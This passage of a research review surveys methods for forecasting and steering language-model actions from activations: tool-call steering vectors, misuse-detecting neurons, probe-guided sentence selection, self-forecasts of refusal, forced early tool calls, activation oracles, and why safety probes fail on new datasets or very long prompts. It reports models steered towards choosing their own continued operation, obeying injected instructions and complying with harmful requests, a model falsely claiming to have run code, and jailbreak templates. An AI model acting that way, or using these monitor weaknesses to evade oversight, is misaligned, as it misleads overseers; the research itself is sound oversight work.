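As a control, the researchers steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no cases in any model or benchmark. The flips from the tool-call vector are therefore unlikely to come from random sampling, or to be an effect that any sufficiently large disturbance would have. The control is less convincing if it was weaker than the main intervention, and the paper mentions applying it only during generation, whereas the tool-call vector also acted on the prompt.

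The flip rates vary much more than the probe's accuracy. The probe was accurate for every combination of model and benchmark, but steering suppressed only 11 percent of GLM's calls on When2Call, and raising the strength from 4 to 12 made almost no difference there. So we can tell little from a probe's accuracy about how easily the same signal can change the action.

The pushes may also have been very large. Taken literally, the formula at α = 12 moves an activation by twelve times the distance between the two averages, far outside the model's normal range. The researchers chose higher strengths for GLM on BFCL because its activations were larger, so they may have rescaled v first. Either way, a flip shows that the model can respond to a push in this direction, but not that ordinary variation in this direction determines the call.

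### Reasoning that justifies the induced call

Steering also changed what the models wrote before they acted. In the "Baby Shark" case, where the only tool was a volume control called set_volume, the unsteered Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. The steered model wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. In another case, the model was steered away from calling a tool. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. The steered model wrote almost three times as much reasoning as the unsteered one, questioned whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and ended by asking the user for more details.

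Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument. Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning rationalises a decision made elsewhere.

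The main limit of the experiment weakens that interpretation. The researchers added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it generated, so the vector could have changed the reasoning, which could then have led to the call. In the set_volume example, the invented justification may have been a cause of the call rather than an excuse for it. For the same reason, the flips do not show that the model's state before generation determines the action by itself.

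Other results in the paper fit the idea that steering works partly through the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, steering at strength 12 suppressed 18 percent of Qwen3-4B's calls on When2Call and induced 29 percent, far less than with reasoning on. If only the state at the end of the prompt mattered, we would not expect several hundred tokens of reasoning to make the model easier to flip. In all eight groups of cases, those that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that resisted, although in one group the difference was only seven tokens. Longer reasoning gives the vector more chances to act, but it may also be a sign that the model was already undecided, which would make those cases easier to flip by any method.

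### A single push at the last prompt token

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the activation at only one position. Their main model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its response shows whether it is calling a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For instance, the model called the tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called the tool, 300 for analysis and 200 for testing.

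The researchers first looked for where the verb's effect is located in the model. They used activation patching, which meant copying a single activation from the "write" run into the "discuss" run and letting the model continue from there. In the early layers, patching the verb's own position restored the tool call. In later layers, the effect moved to the last prompt token, and at layer 24, about two-thirds of the way through the model, patching that token restored the call for every test pair.

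This result is not very surprising. The model predicts its first output token from the last prompt token's activation, so swapping in a late activation from a run that ends in a call should usually produce a call. Using an average instead of a copied activation was more informative. Gong and colleagues subtracted the "discuss" activation from the "write" activation in each of the 300 pairs and averaged the differences to get a single tool-call vector. Adding this vector once, without rescaling it, made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt in the test set, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

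The vector also worked on prompts unlike those that produced it:

- On requests to search the web, query a database or send an email, it induced and suppressed calls in every test pair, after the researchers rescaled it for each type of task.
- On requests that imply a task without naming an action, such as questions starting "Is it true that", subtracting it suppressed 93.1 percent of calls.
- In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, it suppressed 36.7 percent of calls and induced calls in 70 percent of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5 percent and none.

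In the conversations, which are the most realistic test, the vector failed to suppress nearly two-thirds of the calls. Results also differed between the seven models that Gong and colleagues tested. Granite-3.3-8B was the hardest to control, with 35.5 percent of its calls suppressed on the requests that name no action.

The push could not have worked by altering a chain of thought, because there was none: it came at a single token, and the predicted action began with the next one. The experiment shows that one direction at the end of the prompt can control an immediate call, but leaves open whether it could control a call that follows several hundred tokens of reasoning. A direct test would add the vector to a reasoning model only at the last prompt token.

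### A default tendency to call, and what suppresses it

A vector that separates "write" from "discuss" could represent either a signal to call the tool, which "write" switches on, or a signal not to call it, which "discuss" switches on. Subtracting one average from the other doesn't show which, so Gong and colleagues looked at how the difference arises.

They first varied the text surrounding the request: instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template showing how to format a call. With all three present, the model's average probability of calling the tool was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for an analysis request, such as one to discuss the code. Without the template, the probability was practically zero for both kinds of request. With the template alone, it was close to 1 for both. So the template creates a strong tendency to call, and the tool descriptions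 help make that tendency depend on the request. Empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls, so the tendency also requires a task.

To see how the request affects this tendency, the researchers applied transcoders to the MLPs in layers 20 to 23. Transcoders are networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of separate parts, called features. Features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the vector as features that were more active on requests to act. Most features in the largest group they labelled pushed against a tool call. When the researchers switched off the five strongest suppressing features, out of about 655,000, the model called the tool on 25.5 percent of analysis prompts, up from none. The other prompts still led to no call, so these five features explain only part of the suppression.

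The vector therefore seems to reflect mainly the absence of suppression, and analysis-side features also contributed more in the other six models. If this holds generally, a probe that forecasts a call from the end of the prompt may be detecting that nothing in the request discourages one. That would still be a sound basis for a forecast, but it wouldn't show that the model weighs up the situation and forms an intention to act. The evidence comes from screened coding prompts with a fixed surrounding text, and Gong and colleagues caution that requests without an explicit verb may create the same state in another way.

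### Neurons that reveal a mistake without controlling it

Some signals for tool use are easy to read but useless for steering. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) forecast whether six models would call a tool when none applied or fail to call one that the task required. Their detectors read the last prompt token and had AUROCs between about 0.90 and 1.00. They needed only 2 to 16 neurons to forecast an unnecessary call, and one or two to forecast a missing one.

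When Ke and colleagues changed the neurons that the detector relied on, the effect on the call was no greater than in their control conditions. Random sets of neurons of the same size as their full selection predicted the mistakes almost as well, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.011. This suggests that many neurons carry the same information, so the model can still use the others when a few are changed.

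Ke and colleagues got much larger effects from directions they built separately, by averaging the output of thousands of selected neurons in correct runs and in mistaken runs, then taking the difference. These directions could both suppress and induce tool calls, and did so far better than random ones. The researchers then used the detector only to pick out prompts where a mistake was likely, and steered on those prompts with the separate directions. Unnecessary calls fell from 13.1 to 2.6 percent on average, and correct calls on tasks that needed a tool rose from 68.9 to 83.1 percent.

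### Letting the probe choose the next sentence

Kortukov and colleagues dispensed with editing activations altogether. To steer with their sentence-by-sentence probes, they:

1. have the model write several candidates for its next sentence;
2. run each candidate through the model and score its activations with the probe;
3. keep the candidate with the highest predicted probability of the behaviour, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent it;
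4. repeat until the response is complete.

The probes used for this were small and non-linear, and slightly more accurate than linear ones. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced each behaviour on 100 test prompts.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a smaller immediate reward | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Choosing personal wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
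| Choosing its own continued operation | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Following an injected instruction | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Siding with a poster judged to be in the wrong | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

The effects were often smaller in the other three models. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the method reduced compliance with injected instructions only from 79.3 to 72.7 percent. The method can only choose among sentences the model would write anyway, so it has little effect when every likely continuation leads to the same outcome. DeepSeek's outcomes varied between runs on most prompts, which probably made it the easiest of the four to steer this way.

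Kortukov and colleagues compared sentence choice with ordinary steering, which added a difference-of-means vector from finished answers at every generated token. They allowed only strengths that made fewer than 10 percent more responses unusable. Within that limit, sentence choice had a stronger effect than the added vector on three of the six behaviours in the DeepSeek model, about the same effect on one, and a slightly weaker one on refusal and sycophancy. In gpt-oss-20b, the added vector had a stronger effect on three behaviours but ruined almost every response on the other three, where sentence choice still worked. In QwQ-32B, the added vector usually had the stronger effect.

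Choosing sentences did better on text quality than adding the vector. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In the DeepSeek model, adding the vector raised perplexity in 9 of 12 tests, and choosing sentences raised it in one. This advantage is real but expected, because the model itself wrote every candidate sentence, which almost guarantees low perplexity. However, 15 percent of the DeepSeek responses steered towards sycophancy by choosing sentences did not follow the required format. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to write several versions of every sentence.

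The paper presents the comparison as support for its distinction between features that predict a behaviour and features that detect one already in the text. But the two methods use different features and also intervene differently, since one selects text and the other alters activations. Either difference could explain the results. Choosing sentences with a probe trained on finished answers would isolate the effect of the features.

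Using a probe to choose sentences also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. The chosen sentence changes the outcome because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. The probe only has to rank the candidates correctly, and it could do that using a signal that doesn't influence the model's actions. A forecast can therefore help an operator to prevent an action even if nobody knows what causes it. Fayyazi and colleagues also reduced violations in all four model families they tested by intervening when a forecast signalled an unauthorised action.

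### When an accurate probe picks no better than chance

The same approach failed for mistakes in mathematics. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether its solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. They then tried to use it to raise accuracy. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in the two models they tried, and the strongest steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. They also had Qwen2.5-3B write twelve solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest predicted risk of error. Of the solutions kept, 62 percent were right, compared with 56 percent when picking at random and 75 percent when taking the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, choosing with the probe was slightly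 worse than picking at random.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Their steering results are consistent with this, though pushing activations along one direction is unlikely to supply a missing step in a calculation even if the signal were causal. They also blended activations from correct solutions into other attempts, which in one case reduced accuracy to zero. That result is hard to interpret, because the added activations did not match the text the model was continuing and may simply have disrupted the model.

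However, a probe can pick the best of twelve solutions without any causal influence, as long as it can rank solutions to the same problem. This one apparently couldn't do that well. Its AUROC of 0.95 comes from comparing solutions to different problems, where a probe can score highly by recognising which problems are hard. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average scores differed by only 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. A probe meant to choose between continuations of a single run therefore needs to be tested on continuations of the same run.

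## Asking the model, forcing an early answer and decoding activations into words

A probe predicts only the one thing it was trained to predict. A probe for tool calls can detect that a call is coming, but not which file the call will delete. It also needs the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see. To find out what a model will do, researchers can also ask it, make it act before it has reasoned, or train a second model to describe its activations in words.

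### Asking the model whether it will refuse

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud. The requests range from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5). Two paraphrases of each brought the total to 900 data points per model. Each model first forecast whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request. It then received the request in a new conversation, so it could not see its forecast and try to match it. An automatic classifier labelled the responses, counting partial refusals as refusals.

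The table shows how often the forecasts were right, grouped by how often the model actually refused the request.

| Share of responses that were refusals | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
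| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The low scores in the two middle rows are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than they seem. Each request had three versions, and these rows contain the requests where one version ended differently from the other two. Making the same forecast for all three versions could be right at most 67 percent of the time, and the models scored between 56 and 79 percent. Three responses can also only give refusal rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so the design almost rules out a rate between 40 and 60 percent. This weakens Gondil's conclusion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, which is based on finding almost no requests in that range.

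Errors were most common at level 4, the "likely harmful" requests. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7 percent of these and on 9.0 percent of the borderline requests at level 3. These two levels account for about 58 of its 63 errors. In 60 of the 63, it forecast a refusal and then helped. The harm rating a model gave was the best predictor of its errors, although the correlation was weak (0.27). This would make sense if the models partly infer a refusal from how harmful they judge a request to be, a shortcut that a refusal probe can also learn.

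Gondil did not ask a different model to forecast the refusals, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy depends on self-knowledge. It may be little, because a forecast based only on a request's level might do as well. Models refused 0.3 percent of level 3 requests and 57 percent of level 4 requests. If they also answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, forecasting compliance for levels 1 to 3 and refusal for levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93 percent of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 was.

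The models' stated confidence was useful only in some cases. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85 percent of its forecasts and was right on 98.3 percent of those. Llama was right on only 76.3 percent of its most confident forecasts, which is below its overall accuracy. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 percent, because it often declines one part of a request and helps with another.

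### Making the model act at once

Boppana and colleagues interrupted models during their reasoning to see which answer they would give. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, do something similar with tool calls, in order to save time. An agent normally finishes reasoning, calls a tool and waits for the result. If the system could predict the call, it could run the tool while the agent was still reasoning. SPORK gets the prediction from the same model:

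1. Let the model write the first token of its response.
2. Start a second run from that point and insert the opening of a tool call, so that the model has to complete the call immediately.
3. Let the original run reason as usual, sometimes for about 2,000 tokens, until it makes its own call.
4. Use the early result only if the tool's name and all its arguments match the real call exactly.

Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-32B's forced call named the right tool in 74.6 to 99.6 percent of cases. The highest figure is for HotpotQA, which has only one tool, so it isn't evidence of early decisions. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, the forced call named the right one of two tools in 98.3 percent of cases. The lowest figure is for tau2-bench, which has 30 database tools.

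A forced call also can't predict whether the model will use a tool at all. Tau2-bench included 11 turns where the model had not called a tool but the forced run did, and Bai and colleagues judge nine of the forced calls correct. They see these nine as corrections of an overcautious model, but the calls were wrong as forecasts because the model had not called a tool on those turns.

The arguments, such as the words of a search query, are harder to predict. On GAIA, they matched exactly in 7.6 percent of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0 percent after four-fifths of it and 97.5 percent at the end. Random sampling can't explain the early misses, because the researchers switched it off. The 7.6 percent may understate the similarity, since a query that differs by one word counts as a miss. When the forced call didn't match, it still shared a median of 18 opening tokens with the real one.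 But those tokens include the fixed format and usually the tool's name, so the overlap is weak evidence that the queries were similar.

How early the arguments are settled depends on the task. In a separate comparison, calls forced at the start matched the real arguments in 79.2 percent of cases on tau2-bench, 29.6 percent on HotpotQA and 10.9 percent on GAIA. This is probably because the details for a database lookup are often already in the conversation, while the model has to compose a search query. Bai and colleagues also had the smaller Qwen3-4B predict the larger model's calls, and it matched 59.0, 16.1 and 5.6 percent, respectively. The larger model predicts its own calls better than a smaller model from the same family does, but an equally capable model from another family would be a stricter comparison.

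These results limit what we can conclude from an accurate early tool-call probe. The situation may settle the kind of action before the reasoning starts, while the reasoning determines the action's content. For many risks, the content matters more. An operator may not mind that an agent is about to send an email, but will want to know who gets it and what it says.

A forced call shows what the model does when it has to act at once, which may differ from what it was going to do. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used its native tool-call format, the forced call named the same tool as the unforced call in only 4.5 percent of cases. The forced call named the tool for the final goal instead of the one for the next step. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by prompting the model to use a different format.

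### Training a model to put activations into words

LatentQA (2024) trains a language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. The decoder receives the activation in place of a word and the question as ordinary text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) expands the training to about a million examples. Fine-tuning took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, and the equivalent of 90 hours for Llama-3.3-70B.

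A decoder can answer correctly using only information that was already in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls one form of this problem text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the text near the activation and answers from that. If that text is a harmful request, the decoder can guess that the model will refuse, just as a baseline that reads only the text can.

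This problem affects a jailbreak test in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system reduces each token's activation to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned directions, or concepts. A decoder then answers questions using only those concepts. The researchers applied three jailbreak templates to 50 harmful requests and gave the decoder Llama-3.1-8B's activations from the prompt alone. They asked what the assistant was thinking about and counted the answer as a success if it showed awareness of the harmful action. With a template that presents the request as part of a dream, the decoder succeeded in 50 percent of cases, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each succeeded in less than 30 percent.

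This is weak evidence of a forecast, because the harmful action is already in the prompt, and naming it doesn't predict whether the model will comply. Huang and colleagues also resampled each prompt up to ten times until a jailbreak succeeded, then discarded the prompts that never worked. A prompt that Llama refused nine times out of ten could therefore count as a successful jailbreak, even though its activations were the same every time. The test included no failed jailbreaks, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also used the most successful of three question wordings for each method and jailbreak.

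*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of what a model is about to do. In one, the oracle has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. With only the last activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from about 20 tokens, it did as well as Qwen3-8B reading the whole text, and with 50 it did better, though its score was still low at 2.10. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for particular tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

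### The same questions for every method

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. Most of the paper concerns responses that the model has already written, but one test uses only the prompt. The test has 489 multiple-choice questions about how Qwen3.6-27B will respond, with correct answers based on sampled responses. For example, if the prompt asks for a dad joke, the question might be whether the response will open with a greeting, a question to the user, a preamble or the joke itself. Other questions are about which specific example or value the response will name.

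| Forecaster | Input | All questions | Specific example or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations from the prompt | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen with observer training | Prompt | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen, asked about its own response | Prompt | 58% | 62% |
| Qwen, asked about "the model" | Prompt | 50% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model | Prompt | 48% | 35% |
| A different model with observer training | Prompt | 43% | 31% |

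The researchers trained Qwen to take on the observer's role, which is separate from its usual one. They sampled five responses to each training prompt, had another language model write questions and answers about them, and fine-tuned Qwen to give those answers. A different, larger model given the same data scored 20 points lower than Qwen. Accurate forecasts therefore seem to depend on having Qwen's own weights, not just on seeing examples of its behaviour.

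The oracle's 23-point lead over GLM-5.3 is good evidence that it does more than guess what any capable reader would, but weaker evidence that the activations hold something Qwen couldn't work out from the prompt. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it could reconstruct the prompt and then predict what Qwen would write. Its developers also trained it to predict behaviour, and the test questions come from their own dataset. That could explain some of its 8-point lead over the observer.

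A fairer control would train another copy of the same model on the same questions, but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues compared such a model with their own oracles once and found that the two performed similarly, but they are not confident enough in the result to treat it as strong evidence. They note that if the result held on all tasks, oracles would still help researchers locate information inside a model, but would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

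### What each method costs and what it adds

| Method | Access to the model | Training data | Computation per forecast | What it can add to a yes-or-no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ordinary use | None | One short response | Answers to any question, with a stated confidence |
| Forcing an action | Control over the start of the response | None | One tool call, about 50 tokens | The complete action, including its arguments |
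| Decoding activations | Activations, and usually the weights | About a million examples for an activation oracle | One response from a second model | Details that nobody thought to label |

A linear probe needs activations and labelled outcomes, but each forecast takes almost no computation. SPORK took about 0.35 seconds to force a call, because the server could reuse its work on the text shared by both runs. The token probabilities also provide a confidence score, which on GAIA averaged 0.90 for correct tool names and 0.46 for wrong ones.

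Asking the model takes the least setup, but it relies on the model to report its own behaviour accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that standard training rewards accurate statements about the world, not about the model itself. In one of its examples, Qwen falsely claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. A model that hides something it has done may also give a false forecast of its next action.

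Decoders can suggest reasons for an action, but these are hard to verify. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. But the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for other reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a model refused.

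A newer kind of decoder needs no question–answer pairs for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. But the descriptions contain false claims about the text that produced the activation, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training does not make these less frequent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by changing the method. They also found that the decoders improve on every test early in training but can get worse at some auditing tasks when trained for a long time.

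## Whether forecasts hold in unseen situations

Researchers test a probe on labelled cases they have collected, but an operator will use it on unlabelled ones. Some of the studies above kept part of their data out of training to check how well their probes handle new cases. Raghav's leak probe still scored 0.96 on unseen scenarios, Fayyazi and colleagues' probe fell from 0.94 to 0.81 on unfamiliar families of tasks, and Ashok and May's probes did more damage on unfamiliar datasets. The results vary partly because cases can be new in very different ways.

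### What can be new about a case

- In a new dataset, the task stays the same but the wording, topics or format differ. A probe fails here if it relied on some habit of the old wording.
- In a new task, the model has to do something else, such as calculate instead of recalling a fact. What decides the outcome may then have no effect along the probe's direction.
- Longer input adds tokens that have nothing to do with the outcome, and these can drown out the signal or raise false alarms.
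- A new behaviour changes what the forecast is about. Even a small change can matter: one of Jiang and colleagues' probes, trained on successful hacks, ranked most attempted hacks below honest runs.
- A changed model may represent the same information along a different direction, or behave differently on the same prompt.

Any of these changes can make a probe rank cases wrongly, or leave the ranking intact and make only the threshold wrong. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 2 and 3, and two harmless ones −2 and −1, so that a threshold of 0 separates them. In a new dataset, a difference in format lowers every score by 4. The harmful requests now score −2 and −1, and the harmless ones −6 and −5. The AUROC is still 1 because both harmful requests score above both harmless ones, but the probe flags nothing because every score is below 0.

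An operator with some labelled cases from the new source could fix this by moving the threshold to −3. No threshold can fix a probe whose scores no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Both failures lower accuracy at a fixed threshold, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred. A misplaced threshold leaves AUROC unchanged.

### From trivia to arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how far a forecast carries over to new subjects. They used the activation at the last token of a question to forecast whether a model's answer would be correct. They computed a difference-of-means direction from questions in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. The six models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and answered without random sampling.

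The researchers compared this probe with two baselines. One was a classifier trained on the same trivia questions to predict from a numerical summary of a question's text whether the model would answer it correctly. The other was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 percent. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, using the better baseline for each.

| Questions | Probe | Better baseline | Models where the probe won |
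|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.59–0.72 | 6 of 6 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.76 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 5 of 6 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.60–0.67 | 5 of 6 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

The text classifier usually beat the probe on trivia, but the probe nearly always did better on the other factual questions. The text classifier was close to or below chance on simple arithmetic. A comparison on familiar data alone would not have shown this advantage of the activations. The text classifier was fairly simple, though, and a capable language model that read the questions might well recognise that an obscure name makes an error likely.

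The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Ashok and May, whose probes were near chance at predicting wrong answers. This may be partly because Ashok and May used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose open-ended questions to avoid that.

The trivia direction may mostly reflect how familiar the subject is to the model. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" tended to score lowest. A word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends has no subject to recognise, and solving it depends on the steps of the calculation. It's less clear why the direction works for simple sums.

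Directions trained on each dataset's own questions predicted success on that dataset reasonably well. So the activations contained some information about success on word problems, but the direction trained on trivia didn't capture it. Training on more trivia did not help. Performance was the same with 2,560 questions as with the full set of about 48,500, and scores on word problems stayed near chance at every size.

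*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar decline for probes that estimate how uncertain an answer is. The probes did well on familiar data and got worse as the test data became less like it. On unfamiliar data, only one probing method beat a baseline that needs no training, and only in one setting for one model. The baseline uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. That probability is available only after the model has answered, so it can't replace an advance forecast.

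### Probes that learn where a prompt came from

The largest failures come from probes that classify requests as malicious or benign. These probes do not forecast the model's actions, but researchers often train refusal probes on similar data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, built such probes for seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, using final-layer activations at the last prompt token.

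The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. They detected between 0 and 43 percent of the malicious requests in two unseen datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They also flagged 5 to 21 percent of the prompts in Dolly, an unseen benign dataset.

Some of these failures look worse than a misplaced threshold. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.5 percent of the HarmBench requests and 5.4 percent of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it did worse than chance at that threshold. But it may still have ranked most malicious requests above most harmless ones. If the other 94.6 percent of harmless prompts scored below all the malicious ones, the AUROC would be about 0.95. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not AUROC, so the actual AUROC could be anywhere below that.

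Their further experiments give better evidence about what the probes had learned:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95 percent.
- The researchers replaced the harmful content in malicious requests but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the resulting harmless requests.
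- When the researchers paraphrased these harmless requests to change their structure as well, the probes correctly passed 83 to 100 percent of them.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-alarm rate was 40 to 80 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their conclusion is convincing for these probes, but the training data made this result likely. When every malicious prompt comes from one source and every benign prompt from another, a probe can separate the groups by any difference in style between the sources. When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5 percent of the requests correctly, so the models themselves could detect the harm.

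Probes trained on more varied data seem to transfer better. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench when HarmBench was left out of training. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had caught only 7.5 and 29 percent of HarmBench requests. The two studies used different training data and metrics, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the added variety.

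David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input. Reading the activation at the end of this instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. On HarmBench with Llama, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The gain was small for Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored close to the maximum. This method suits filtering inputs better than forecasting behaviour, because the instruction puts the model in a state it would not otherwise be in when it acts.

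A refusal probe can also learn to tell which collection a prompt came from. Testing the probe on new data can rule this out only if each new collection includes both refused and accepted prompts.

### Very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The probes had trouble with the longer prompts. These probes classify inputs rather than forecast actions.

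These probes score every token and combine the scores, rather than reading only the last token of the prompt. If they use a simple average, a short malicious passage barely affects the result in a long prompt. Suppose a malicious request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

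Taking the highest token score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance of setting off the alarm. As a compromise, the researchers averaged over every run of ten consecutive tokens, with weights that the probe learns, and took the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token and prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a malicious passage.

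| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens (linear) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores over all tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
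| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm columns cover ordinary traffic, not harmless questions about cybersecurity. All the methods in the first three rows handled short prompts tolerably but flagged almost none or almost all of the long ones. For each method, length seems to have shifted the scores of malicious and harmless prompts in the same direction while the threshold stayed fixed. Some of these probes might have worked better with a separate threshold for long prompts, but we can't tell how many from error rates at a single threshold.

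Including long prompts in training also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. Attacks that developed over several turns of conversation remained difficult, and the probe based on ten-token averages missed 26 percent of them. Kramár and colleagues also report that their improvements did little against people who try to evade detection.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. This is evidence that activation probes are practical at scale, but the deployed probes detect misuse in requests, so their deployment is weak evidence of how well probes would forecast Gemini's own next action. The error rates in the table also come from test sets rather than live use.

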